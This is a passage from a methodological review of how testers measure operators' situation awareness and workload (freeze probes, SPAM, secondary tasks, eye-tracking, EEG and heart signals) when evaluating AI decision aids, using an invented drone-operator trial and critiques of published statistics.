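Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, checked 38 papers on SA and performance and found that ten had treated repeated measurements of the same people as independent. One paper had ten participants, but its p-value for a correlation of 0.32 was calculated as if there were 54, which gave p below 0.02. With ten participants, p is about 0.37.

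More answers would make the scores more reliable. Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review for the US Air Force, defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than random error:

reliability = Var(true score) / [Var(true score) + Var(error)]

Adding up more answers raises this share if the answers tend to agree. But a single total can hide opposite changes, for example if the aid improves awareness of vehicles and worsens awareness of fuel. Endsley therefore recommended scoring each question separately, and had found that 30 to 60 answers per question in each condition were enough. The invented trial falls short, averaging only 18 answers per question.

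Guessing also inflates the percentages. If every question had four equally likely answers, an operator who knew nothing would still score 25%. Scores of 61% and 72% would then mean that operators knew about 48% and 63% of the answers and guessed the rest.

### SPAM, real-time probes and observers

Testers can rarely freeze a real mission. Endsley suggested that they might question one pilot in flight while another took the controls, but urged extreme caution. SPAM avoids this problem by keeping the task running and the displays on. The operator usually gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready, and the testers time the reply. Most operators can find the right answer eventually, so the main score is response time. An operator who already knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to look takes a little longer, and one who has lost track has to search.

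Reply time also depends on how busy the operator is. Suppose operators in the invented trial take 3 seconds to reply with the aid and 4.5 seconds without it. The aid may have improved their SA, or unaided operators may need an extra 1.5 seconds to stop searching an image before they think about the question. In the second case, their SA is the same in both missions and the whole difference comes from workload.

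Letting operators accept a question when they are ready should reduce this problem, and testers can treat the delay before acceptance as a sign of workload. But operators will tend to answer in quiet moments, so testers learn least about the busy ones. Operators can also trade accuracy for speed. An operator who answers in 2 seconds with 75% accuracy does not clearly have better SA than one who takes 4 seconds with 95% accuracy.

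Other real-time probes are questions that testers ask during the task and the operator cannot postpone. Testers can build these questions into the scenario. For example, a colleague playing headquarters might radio to ask which aircraft can stay for another 20 minutes, and the operator need not know that it is a test. But such a question can prompt the operator to check something they had forgotten, and so improve the SA the testers are trying to measure.

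Another option is to have experts observe pilots instead of asking the pilots questions. In Garland and Endsley's volume, Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag explain that they rejected SAGAT because they wanted a measure that would also work during routine training in real aircraft. They wrote sudden events into simulated air battles, such as enemy fighters diving to break radar contact, and inferred SA from how pilots reacted. Two retired fighter pilots rated 40 F-15 flight leaders without knowing how the leaders' own squadrons had rated their SA. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.56. This is respectable agreement, but both sets depend on what a pilot visibly does, so a pilot who understood the situation but flew badly could still get a low rating.

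### Endsley's comparison of SAGAT and SPAM

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the techniques using 243 studies. It defined sensitivity as the percentage of studies in which a technique detected a difference in SA that researchers had reason to expect, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 73% for real-time probes and 64% for SPAM. SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that tested for these effects (40%), while none of 11 studies found either effect for SAGAT. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well.

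Endsley created SAGAT, so the choices behind these figures deserve a close look. The 94% sensitivity comes from 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, sensitivity was 85.5%. Judging a technique by studies that used it properly is reasonable, but the comparison with SPAM is fair only if the SPAM studies had to meet an equally strict standard.

Bakdash and colleagues object that Endsley gave a study full credit if at least one of its results was significant, however many others were not. Researchers often analyse SAGAT question by question, which raises the risk of a false positive (to 40% with ten questions), just as testing the NASA-TLX subscales separately does. SAGAT may therefore have had more chances than SPAM to produce a significant result.

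Bakdash and colleagues could measure the resulting exaggeration for one part of the analysis, the link between SA and performance. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so, which gave about 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues averaged all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers and got 0.29. The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each test in such a paper has a 41% chance of being significant, but the chance that at least one of the three is significant is 79%. SAGAT may well be more sensitive than SPAM, but how much more is uncertain because Bakdash and colleagues did not recalculate the sensitivity figures.

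### Objections to freezing the task

De Winter and colleagues raise six objections to SAGAT, which they believe apply to any technique that freezes the task. One is that operators forget things before they can report them. They cite an experiment by Leo Gugerty in which people needed 14 seconds to report the positions of all the cars and forgot some of them in that time. Endsley replies that people in earlier tests could answer questions for five or six minutes after a freeze without measurable forgetting, and that multiple-choice questions help them remember. Both findings could be right if experts remember a situation that makes sense to them better than most people remember the positions of scattered cars.

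Fracker warns that operators may instead know more during a freeze than they did during the task. Fracker contrasts battlefield generals, who must grasp what is happening under pressure, with armchair generals, who have time to reflect. An operator in front of a blank screen has no aircraft to manage and can work out what must have been going on. A strict time limit reduces this problem and also leaves less time for forgetting.

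The second objection is that operators may behave differently after an interruption. De Winter and colleagues cite a study by McGowan and Banbury in which freezes made performance worse. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who each flew 15 simulated missions against four enemy aircraft. In five missions they knew there would be no freeze, in five they were told a freeze might happen, but none did, and in five they got the same warning and a two-minute freeze. They shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions (p = 0.86). They died slightly more often when they were warned of a freeze that never came, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.22).

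Six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect. The analysis also treated the 90 missions as independent, so differences in skill between the pilots counted as noise and made any effect of the freezes harder to detect. Endsley's precaution of running half the missions without freezes and comparing performance is sensible, though in the invented trial it would mean flying extra missions.

De Winter and colleagues argue that SAGAT answers reflect awareness only indirectly, because filling in a form in front of a blank screen is so unlike the task. They also argue that people act on information they cannot report, as experienced drivers do when they change gear without thinking. Endsley accepts that some processing is automatic but maintains that people can still recall what they processed. This dispute matters more for steering a vehicle, which becomes automatic with practice, than for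 deciding whether to report a target.

The fifth objection is that a few freezes cannot show how SA changes over time. If an operator in the invented trial loses track of the situation for two minutes, three random freezes have only about a one in nine chance of catching the lapse. This makes SAGAT a poor way to find out when and why a particular operator got into trouble. The limitation matters less when comparing two designs, because freezes across many missions will catch some of the lapses.

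The last objection is the most relevant to AI aids. People rely on displays instead of memorising information, and SAGAT takes the displays away. De Winter and colleagues describe a study by Guy Walker and others in which teams planned together by voice alone, with video or over a data link. SAGAT scores fell as the equipment became richer, probably because people with more information on screen had less need to memorise it. A tester who relied on those scores would have chosen voice alone.

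The same thing could happen in the invented trial. If the aid leaves a box around every vehicle it finds, operators have little reason to remember where the vehicles are, and their SAGAT scores might fall even though they are managing the search better. Under SPAM, they would get credit for finding the answer on the screen. But a low SAGAT score would still be useful if the display might fail, since it shows how little the operators could recall without it.

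### A test against eye movements

De Winter and colleagues propose measuring SA by whether people look at the right things at the right time. They compared this measure with a freeze test in an experiment with 86 students at a technical university. The students watched six dials in seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. After each video the screen went blank, and they drew where each pointer had been.

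The freeze score was the percentage of the 42 dials for which a student drew the pointer on the correct side of the line. The eye score was the percentage of crossings for which the student looked at the dial within half a second of the crossing. Performance was the percentage of crossings for which the student pressed the bar in that period.

The average freeze score was 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the students guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer for about 15% of the dials. When they were asked which dial they would respond to next, they were right 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The correlation with performance was 0.20 for the freeze score and 0.78 for the eye score.

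Much of the gap between the two correlations may come from how the experimenters calculated the scores. With 42 answers that are each right or wrong, chance alone would give the freeze scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, and their actual standard deviation was 8.6. By Fracker's definition, the reliability of the freeze score was therefore about 0.2, and even a perfect measure of performance could not have correlated with it at much more than 0.45. The eye score was based on about 600 crossings per student, so it contained far less random error.

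The eye score also had a built-in advantage because the experimenters calculated it from the same crossings and one-second periods as performance. Students pressed the bar for 61% of crossings when they had looked at the dial in that period and 28% when they had not. Unsurprisingly, people who look at a signal are more likely to respond to it. De Winter and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether eye movements predict later performance.

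The pointers also moved at random, which left little to understand and little basis for prediction, so the experiment tested level 1 SA at most. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably remember more in a meaningful task, such as running a power plant, and that drivers sometimes look straight at a hazard without seeing it. Their results suggest that eye movements are a good measure of whether operators are monitoring their displays, but do not show that eye tracking can replace questions about what the displays mean. Other researchers, including Smith, Endsley (a different Endsley) and Clark (2026) in *Predicting Situation Awareness From Physiological Signals*, are trying to infer SA from a wider range of body signals.

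### The 2026 meta-review

In *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi reviewed 14 systematic reviews of SA measures, which covered more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. Most tools had little evidence behind them. SAGAT had the most evidence of validity, and Moens and colleagues concluded that it may be the best choice for now, but noted concerns about its practicality.

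This recommendation does not settle the dispute over Endsley's figures, because the main evidence for SAGAT's validity came from Endsley's own reviews. There was also little evidence on its reliability. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT answers (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 across sets of questions. Testers write new questions for each task, so good results with one set may not carry over to another. The reviewers want researchers to publish their questions so that others can judge and reuse them.

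## Secondary tasks as a measure of spare capacity

Testers can also give operators a secondary task to see how much capacity the main task leaves free. Suppose operators in the invented trial manage their aircraft equally well with and without the AI aid, but also have to answer messages from headquarters. If they answer faster with the aid, it has probably left them more spare capacity. Reply times can therefore reveal a difference in workload even when performance on the main task does not change, as Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) explain in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* They add that time, unlike a rating, has a true zero, so 6 seconds is twice as long as 3. But an operator who takes twice as long to reply does not necessarily have half as much spare capacity.

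Secondary-task performance measures spare capacity only if operators maintain their performance on the main task, the two tasks compete for the same mental resources, and operators keep dividing their attention between them in the same way.

### Dual-task cost

Dual-task cost is the percentage by which people slow down on the secondary task compared with doing it alone:

dual-task cost = (reply time during the mission − reply time alone) / reply time alone × 100%

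In the invented trial, the operator answers each message by looking up a call sign on a list and typing it. Operators with nothing else to do take 4.0 seconds. During the mission they take 6.0 seconds without the aid, a dual-task cost of (6.0 − 4.0)/4.0 = 50%, and 5.0 seconds with it, a dual-task cost of 25%. The aid halves the dual-task cost but shortens replies by only a sixth. A dual-task cost of 25% does not mean that operators have 75% of their capacity free.

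The figures mean different things depending on why replies slow down. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, describe two explanations. One is that tasks share a limited pool of capacity, so each gets less. The other is that some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so a message has to wait.

Waiting time alone could produce the figures in the example. Suppose an unaided operator inspects images without pause, spends 4 seconds on each, and answers a message only after finishing the current image. A message that arrives at a random moment waits 2 seconds on average, so the reply takes 6.0 seconds. If the aid leaves the operator inspecting images only half the time, the average wait is 1 second and the reply takes 5.0. But the average wait would also be 1 second if the aid cut each inspection to 2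 seconds and the operator went straight on to the next image. The dual-task cost would still fall to 25%, even though the operator would have no more free time than before.

### When the assumptions fail

Faster replies are good news only if operators still put the aircraft first. Suppose the aid frees no capacity, but operators trust it so much that they turn to each message sooner and neglect the aircraft. Their replies could speed up from 6.0 to 5.0 seconds, exactly as if the aid had helped. To find out, the testers have to score the main task as well, for example by recording how many low-fuel warnings operators deal with within 30 seconds:

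| What the aid does | Dual-task cost, without aid → with aid | Fuel warnings handled in time, without aid → with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Frees capacity | 50% → 25% | 90% → 90% |
| Leads operators to neglect the aircraft | 50% → 25% | 90% → 70% |

The second assumption fails if the tasks barely compete. Multiple resource theory predicts that hearing the messages and answering aloud would interfere less with searching images. Replies might take 4.2 seconds in both missions, only 5% longer than baseline, and the testers might wrongly conclude that neither mission was demanding. Tasks can also compete for hands or eyes. An operator who must let go of a joystick to type will reply slowly even if the mission requires little thought.

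Operators can also change their strategy between missions. An operator might answer every message at once in the first mission, then find it easier to save up several and answer them together. If this adds 3 seconds to the average reply, dual-task cost rises by 75 percentage points even though the mission is no harder. Balancing the order of the missions helps if the change comes with practice, but not if the aid itself prompts it.

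Even when all three assumptions hold, slow replies do not necessarily mean overload. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) notes that bored or drowsy people also react slowly. Several teams have found that drivers react more slowly when a car partly drives itself. Biondi's team attributed this to low workload and lost vigilance, while others attributed it to the extra work of watching the automation. Reaction times alone cannot show which explanation is right, so Biondi recommends also collecting ratings or physiological signals. Testers of AI aids face the same ambiguity, because an aid that leaves an operator with almost nothing to do could slow replies as much as one that needs constant checking.

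### The Detection Response Task

Some secondary tasks are artificial probes unrelated to the job. The best-known is the Detection Response Task (DRT), which ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016; ISO 17488) sets out mainly for measuring how much drivers' attention suffers when they use a phone or media player. Every 3 to 5 seconds, the participant sees a light or feels a vibration and presses a button as quickly as possible. According to Stojmenova and Sodnik's *Detection-Response Task* (2018), a response between 100 milliseconds and 2.5 seconds after the signal counts as a hit, and testers report both the average response time and the percentage of hits. They need both because a missed signal has no response time, so the average leaves out the moments when the participant was too busy to respond.

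Testers choose a signal that the main task won't mask. An operator searching images might miss a light by looking elsewhere. A vibration avoids this problem. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment* used one on the forearm because the simulated infantry squad leader's job already involved sights and sounds. Stojmenova and Sodnik also favour a tone for some uses, although the 2016 standard does not cover tones.

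Boehm and colleagues used the DRT with 46 people who managed three, five or seven simulated uncrewed aircraft. A full tank of fuel lasted 20 seconds. Participants hovered over an aircraft to check its fuel and clicked to refuel it. They lost points if they refuelled before the level dropped to 25%, and the aircraft crashed if they refuelled too late. Meanwhile, a small motor vibrated on their shoulder, and they responded with a foot pedal because one hand was using the mouse and the other had sensors on it. The experimenters told them to prioritise the aircraft. Each person completed 21 two-minute blocks on each of two days, with the three fleet sizes in mixed order.

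Participants responded more slowly and missed more vibrations as the number of aircraft rose. The DRT was therefore sensitive to a difference in demand that was also obvious from performance on the main task. It could also pick up changes within a block, which a questionnaire after the mission could not show. Responses were slower in the few seconds after participants had checked, refuelled or lost an aircraft.

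Practice also affected the results. From the first day to the second, responses became 5.4% faster with three aircraft and 3.7% faster with five or seven. Testers who measured an old system one day and a new one the next could mistake a practice effect of this size for a benefit of the new system.

Some participants largely ignored the probe to protect the main task. Before analysing the changes within blocks, Boehm and colleagues excluded people who had missed more than 45% of the vibrations with at least two of the three fleet sizes, which removed seven people on the first day and five on the second. The exclusions are understandable, since response times are not very informative when someone rarely responds. But some of these people may have been the most overloaded, and leaving them out would make the task look easier than it was.

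White, Rose and colleagues (2026) used the DRT to test an AI aid in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*. They asked 20 computer science students to read pieces of code, half of them with access to the chatbot Gemini. Responses to the vibration were 11.2% slower when students had the chatbot, although their workload ratings hardly changed. This slowing is not a dual-task cost as defined above, because the baseline was reading without the chatbot, not the DRT alone.

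Students typed only when they had the chatbot, and typing interfered with pressing the response button on their finger, so White and colleagues excluded responses during typing. Had they included them, the slowing would have been 13.5%, with about a sixth of it due to this interference. Typing cannot explain the whole effect, because students still responded 6.9% more slowly in a quiz after each piece of code if they had used the chatbot beforehand, even though nobody typed or had the chatbot during the quiz.

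### Messages as an embedded secondary task

An embedded secondary task is one that already belongs to the job. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, used chat messages as the secondary task, a method Cummings developed with Stephanie Guerlain. Forty-two US Navy personnel supervised simulated Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that operators can redirect in flight. They watched the missiles on a map and redirected them when the situation or their orders changed. Navy ships already used chat, so questions from a superior in a chat window seemed natural. The superior might ask how many targets were not receiving enough missiles, or which missile could reach a certain target soonest.

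Cummings used reply time as a measure of workload and the correctness of the answer as a measure of SA. Reply times indicated higher workload when operators were redirecting missiles than when they were only monitoring them, and when they had more missiles or more complex scenarios. Correctness did not differ significantly with workload. Under SPAM, testers would have scored the same reply times as a measure of SA instead.

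Questions about the mission also make it hard to calculate a dual-task cost. Operators need to see the missiles to say which will arrive first, so they cannot do this secondary task entirely on its own. Testers could show them a quiet scenario that needs no action, but even watching that takes some attention. The call-sign messages in the invented trial avoid this problem but are less like real work.

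The experimenters repeatedly told the Navy operators that redirecting missiles came first and chat came last, but many still answered all their messages before dealing with an urgent change of target. Cummings classed operators as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after being told to redirect a missile, and found that chatty operators performed worse overall (r = −0.29, p = 0.008). This evidence is weaker than the p-value alone would indicate. With 42 independent people, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.06, so the analysis probably counted more than one test session per person. Cummings also calls the analysis exploratory because it was not planned in advance.

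Even so, ignoring instructions on this scale undermines the spare-capacity argument. When operators put the messages first, a fast reply may mean that they left a missile waiting rather than that they had capacity to spare. Boehm and colleagues had the opposite problem, because some people neglected the buzzer. A message from a superior may be harder to ignore than an artificial probe because the message might matter and the probe obviously doesn't.

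### Measuring how much the main task slows down

Testers can also measure how much the extra task harms performance on the main one. He, Li and colleagues did this in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (October 2026), in which 16 people collected rocks with a simulated robotic arm on a lunar rover. With manual control, they steered the arm with a joystick throughout. With gaze-assisted control, they looked at a rock or a place to put it and pressed a button to confirm, and the arm completed the movement automatically.

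Participants worked with no alerts, routine alerts or emergency alerts. The alerts were spoken and came every 8 to 15 seconds. Participants could acknowledge a routine alert by pressing either of two buttons, but for an emergency alert they had to tell "temperature high" from "oxygen low" and press the matching button. They placed the rocks either anywhere on a platform 30 cm wide or in a 10 cm square. Everyone completed all twelve combinations.

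He and colleagues calculated dual-task cost as the percentage by which the alerts lengthened the time to move a rock:

dual-task cost = (time per rock with alerts − time per rock without) / time per rock without × 100%

In the invented trial, by contrast, dual-task cost measures how much the mission slows replies to messages. The cost that He and colleagues calculated would be zero if operators protected the main task perfectly, however hard they were working. A cost above zero means that the alerts disrupted the main task, so reply times are no longer a simple measure of spare capacity. We cannot calculate how much the main task slowed replies to alerts, because the study reports no reply times for people who only answered alerts.

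The average costs were:

| Placement | Alerts | Joystick | Gaze-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the platform | Routine | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Anywhere on the platform | Emergency | 20.2% | 7.1% |
| In the small square | Routine | 11.9% | 1.0% |
| In the small square | Emergency | 2.7% | 1.2% |

None of the four differences between joystick and gaze-assisted control was significant after correction for multiple tests. With all conditions combined, alerts increased the time per rock by a factor 8% larger with the joystick (95% confidence interval 1% to 15%). The speed and accuracy of replies to the alerts did not differ significantly between the two kinds of control, so there is no sign that people moved rocks faster by neglecting the alerts. The raw NASA-TLX score was lower with gaze-assisted control, at 18.3 against 32.5. Participants gave one set of ratings for each kind of control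 after all twelve trials, so the ratings cannot show whether the alerts raised workload.

He and colleagues think the arm's autonomy reduced competition between moving it and answering alerts. This is plausible, but two other things could explain the smaller slowdown. An arm moving by itself does not slow down while the operator answers an alert, even if the alert takes all the operator's attention. Participants also steered the arm and answered alerts with the same hand-held controller, so some of the slowing with the joystick may have occurred because their thumbs were busy. Whatever the reason, an astronaut would benefit from the time saved. Moving a rock took 18.4 seconds on average with gaze-assisted control and 47.7 with the joystick. For the small square, however, participants successfully placed 94% of rocks with the joystick and 88% with gaze-assisted control.

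### Whether the extra task changes the job

The main objection to secondary tasks is that they alter the work they are supposed to measure. Stojmenova and Sodnik tested this by asking people to drive at a constant speed on a simulated motorway, with and without the detection response task (DRT). Average speed hardly changed, but acceleration varied significantly more with all three kinds of signal. Drivers who also did a memory task took longer over it with the DRT. Pupil size did not change significantly, which Stojmenova and Sodnik take as evidence that the DRT adds no mental load, but a null result is weak evidence for that. Biondi considers the interference minimal, especially in real-world tasks.

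Even a small disturbance can distort a comparison if one system leaves operators closer to their limit. Suppose the mission in the invented trial takes 90% of an operator's time without the aid and 70% with it, and the messages take another 20%. The unaided operator then needs 110% of the available time and starts to miss targets, while the aided operator needs 90% and can still keep up. The testers would credit the aid with preventing failures that the messages caused.

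Cummings argues that embedded tasks avoid this objection because they do not fundamentally change the job. That is true only if operators would receive similar messages at a similar rate in real operations. If headquarters normally sends five messages an hour and the testers send 30, the workload is unrealistic even if each message is realistic. The Tomahawk experiment also shows that even a realistic task can pull people away from more urgent work. This may be the most useful result for a commander, since real chat could have the same effect. But a tester who wants to measure spare capacity has reason to prefer an artificial probe, which operators are less tempted to put first.

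With either kind of task, testers can check for interference by having operators fly some missions without it. If operators in the invented trial handle 90% of fuel warnings in time without messages and 89% with them, the testers can be fairly comfortable using reply times to compare the two missions. If the figure drops to 75% with messages, the messages are interfering with managing the aircraft, and the testers can no longer treat reply time as a measure of spare capacity.

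## Eye-tracking and other physiological measures

Sensors can record an operator's eye, heart and brain activity throughout a mission without giving the operator anything extra to do. They can therefore show when workload rose, which a questionnaire after the mission cannot, and they disturb the main task less than a secondary task does. But testers have to rule out other causes of a change in the signals. For example, pupils widen with mental effort, but also in a dim room.

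### What an eye-tracker records

An eye-tracker films the eyes, usually under infrared light, and its software works out where the person is looking and how wide the pupils are. At 60 readings per second, a common rate, a 60-minute mission in the hypothetical trial would produce 216,000 readings per operator. The software sorts these into fixations, when the eyes hold almost still, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations.

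The number of fixations depends on the thresholds that researchers choose. *Rethinking infrastructure design*, a study of pedestrians, counted a fixation when gaze stayed within 100 pixels for at least 25 milliseconds. *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators* (Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani, 2025), a review of 26 studies, describes an experiment that counted only fixations longer than 80 milliseconds. The lower threshold picks up more short fixations, so the average durations from the two studies are not comparable.

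Testers also divide the screen into areas of interest, such as the map, the fuel gauges and each aircraft's video. They can then calculate several measures:

| Measure | What it is | Why it may change with workload or SA | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | Average width of the pupil | Pupils widen with mental effort | Light, stress |
| Fixation duration | Average length of a fixation | Difficult information may take longer to read | Fatigue, thresholds, screen content |
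| Blink rate | Blinks per minute | People blink less when they have a lot to watch | Fatigue, speech, dry air |
| Dwell time | Total time spent looking at an area | It shows which information the operator is monitoring | Size, position and readability of the area |
| Scan entropy | How unpredictable the pattern of looking is | Scanning may narrow or lose its order under pressure | Screen layout, experience, personal habit |

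Light is a serious problem for pupil measurements. If the AI aid in the invented trial draws bright boxes on a dark image, operators' pupils may shrink, and testers could mistake this for a drop in workload. Matching the brightness of the two displays can reduce this risk. Even when light isn't the cause, wider pupils don't necessarily mean overload. In *Using EEG and eye-tracking as indicators* (2025), a study relevant to air traffic control, pupils widened as SA improved.

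Fatigue can mask the effect of workload on blink rate. Harder visual work makes people blink less, but in one experiment that Russo and colleagues reviewed, five people blinked more as a long session with uncrewed aircraft went on. An operator who is both overloaded and tired might therefore blink at a normal rate. People also tend to blink more while talking, which can skew a comparison between two versions of a system if one requires more radio calls.

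The evidence on fixation duration is mixed. In another experiment in the review, the pupils of 19 US Navy and Marine Corps student pilots and flight officers widened under high workload, but their fixation duration did not change significantly. Tripp and Nelson found that fixation duration did vary with task difficulty among people doing the work of intelligence analysts.

Dwell time shows how operators divide their attention. In another experiment covered by the review, 96 students monitored three automated sensor feeds and looked at each for about the same time, even though some were less reliable. A tester could conclude that the students were not checking the less reliable feeds more closely, which would be hard to learn from a workload rating.

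### Calculating scan entropy

There are two common versions of scan entropy. Stationary entropy measures how evenly fixations spread across the areas of interest:

stationary entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of fixations on area i. Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one:

transition entropy = −Σ pᵢ Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here p(j|i) is the probability that an operator who is looking at area i will look at area j next.

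Suppose an operator looks equally often at the videos from four aircraft. Stationary entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four areas. If the operator always checks the aircraft in the same order, transition entropy is 0. If the operator picks the next video at random from the other three, transition entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a problem with aircraft 3 then draws 70% of the fixations and the others get 10% each, stationary entropy falls to 1.36 bits.

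That fall could be good or bad. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* describes earlier work in which entropy fell as pilots dealt with in-flight emergencies, and interprets the fall as more focused scanning. But the operator in the example may also have forgotten the other three aircraft. There is also no single ideal pattern to compare operators with. In a small experiment that Russo and colleagues reviewed, the four best performers each scanned the screen differently.

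Entropy also depends on how researchers divide the screen into areas. Four areas allow 12 transitions. *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* used squares of 30 by 30 pixels, which would divide a standard 1920 by 1080 screen into 2,304 squares and allow more than five million transitions. No operator makes that many eye movements in an hour, so most of the possible transitions would never occur and the entropy estimates would be unstable. Testers should choose the areas before the trial and use the same ones for both displays.

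### Looking without understanding

Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026) warn in *Windows into the mind* that people can look straight at an instrument without taking in what it shows. *Measuring Situation Awareness* says that eye-tracking captures visual attention and is therefore useful for measuring level 1 SA, perception. This fits the experiment by de Winter and colleagues, in which gaze was closely related to how well students monitored a set of dials that required almost no interpretation.

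Testers who rely on gaze alone can also underestimate an operator's SA. An operator may know that an aircraft is low on fuel because an alarm sounded or because they remember the last reading, even though the eye-tracker recorded no glance at the gauge.

### Signals from the heart and brain

Heart-rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between heartbeats. As mental effort increases, heart rate tends to rise and HRV tends to fall. Heat, noise, pain, caffeine and movement also affect the heart. So does speech, because talking changes breathing, which changes the heart's rhythm.

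Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity, which researchers split into frequency bands. Harder mental work typically increases theta activity (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) at the front of the head and reduces alpha activity (about 8 to 13) further back. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the head and estimates how much oxygen the blood near the brain's surface is carrying, because active regions receive more oxygen-rich blood. EEG measures the timing of changes in brain activity more precisely than fNIRS but is less precise about their location.

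Mental fatigue can look much like workload in these signals. Hamann and Carstengerdes explain that both raise theta activity at the front of the head, but fatigue raises alpha activity while workload lowers it. The two effects on alpha may cancel out, so an adaptive system could fail to detect that a pilot is both overloaded and exhausted. Fatigue becomes visible in EEG after about 45 minutes of a task. In the invented trial, with its 60-minute missions, balancing the order of aided and unaided missions should protect the comparison between them, but not a comparison between the start and end of a mission.

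Hamann and Carstengerdes tried to separate mental workload from fatigue. In one experiment, 35 people did a memory task at four levels of difficulty for about 45 minutes. In a second, people did the task at one level for 90 minutes, so that fatigue increased but workload stayed about the same. EEG and fNIRS together distinguished all four levels of difficulty. But the frontal EEG measures that rose with workload also rose with fatigue, and the fNIRS results were inconclusive. Researchers therefore could not tell from frontal brain activity whether a pilot's workload or fatigue had increased.

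### The Air Force study of simulated drone operations

*Physiological Indicators of Workload in a Remotely Piloted Aircraft Simulation* (Hoepf, Middendorf and colleagues, 2015) compared eye, heart and brain measures at a US Air Force laboratory. Six students and recent graduates used cameras on simulated aircraft to follow people on motorcycles, clicking on the video to keep them in view. They also answered spoken questions, such as how long a flight of 240 nautical miles would take. Over four days, each person completed 32 trials of about seven minutes each.

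The experimenters tried to raise workload in three ways: by adding a second target that required a second aircraft, by sending targets through a city instead of open country, and by adding haze. The second target and the city route lowered performance and raised NASA-TLX ratings. The haze did neither, so a good measure of workload should have changed with the first two but not with the haze. The averages were as follows, with an asterisk for statistically significant changes:

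| Measure | One target → two | Country → city | Clear → haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (raw) | 32.1 → 54.6* | 39.1 → 47.6* | 43.3 → 43.5 |
| HRV (change in heart rate between beats, Hz) | 0.0555 → 0.0517* | 0.0542 → 0.0530* | 0.0533 → 0.0539 |
| Blink duration (milliseconds) | 109.9 → 100.5* | 106.4 → 104.1* | 105.3 → 105.1 |
| Blinks per minute | 21.7 → 16.3 | 19.6 → 18.3* | 19.2 → 18.8 |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 3.84 → 4.09* | 3.92 → 4.01 | 4.06 → 3.87* |
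| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70.0 → 71.4 | 70.8 → 70.7 | 70.5 → 70.9 |

Only HRV and blink duration passed all three tests. Heart rate did not respond significantly to anything. Blink rate fell by a quarter when a second target appeared, but the change was not significant (p = 0.10). With only six participants, this result is weak evidence that blink rate is insensitive.

Pupil size depends on light as well as workload. Haze shrank pupils by 0.19 mm even though it did not change workload. Hoepf and colleagues measured the screens and found that the hazy scenes were almost twice as bright as the clear ones. The second target widened pupils by 0.25 mm, so in a real mission a patch of fog could hide most of the effect of doubling the number of targets.

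Even the successful measures would be hard to use as an alarm. The second target lowered HRV by 0.0038, but judging from the standard errors, people differed from one another by about 0.012, roughly three times as much, so each operator would need a personal baseline. The city route shortened the average blink by only 2.3 milliseconds. A change that small can show up in an average over many trials, but it is of little use for assessing an operator at a particular moment.

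The second target also forced people to look back and forth between two videos, so the changes in blinking may reflect visual demand more than overall mental effort. Hoepf and colleagues cite a study of pilots by Hankins and Wilson in which eye activity was the only measure related to workload in visually demanding parts of a flight, while heart rate was related to workload in parts that depended heavily on instruments. Results for heart measures also vary between tasks. Tripp and Nelson found no significant change in heart rate or HRV as the analysts' task became harder.

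The EEG results were confusing. Alpha activity rose at several sites when people tracked two targets, although it usually falls under high workload. Hoepf and colleagues suspect that electrical signals from the extra eye movements contaminated the recordings, because their software did not remove all of those signals. They also compared 49 EEG measures, from seven sites and seven frequency bands, across three changes in the task. Those 147 comparisons would produce about seven significant results by chance.

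### Predicting SA without freezing the task

If sensors could estimate SA, testers would not need to stop the simulation to ask questions. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, 31 people did simulated piloting tasks, such as managing fuel and taking over from a failing autopilot. They wore six sensors, which recorded EEG, fNIRS, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweat. The 24-minute simulation froze twelve times, and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions at each freeze, six for each level of SA. The researchers then built statistical models to predict the SA scores from the sensor signals.

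They judged the models by Q², which compares a model's errors on withheld data with the errors from simply predicting the average score:

Q² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model is no better than predicting the average. The results were:

| SA score | All sensors in one model | A model for each of the six sensors, then combined | EEG and eye-tracking only |
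|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Level 2, comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Level 3, projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

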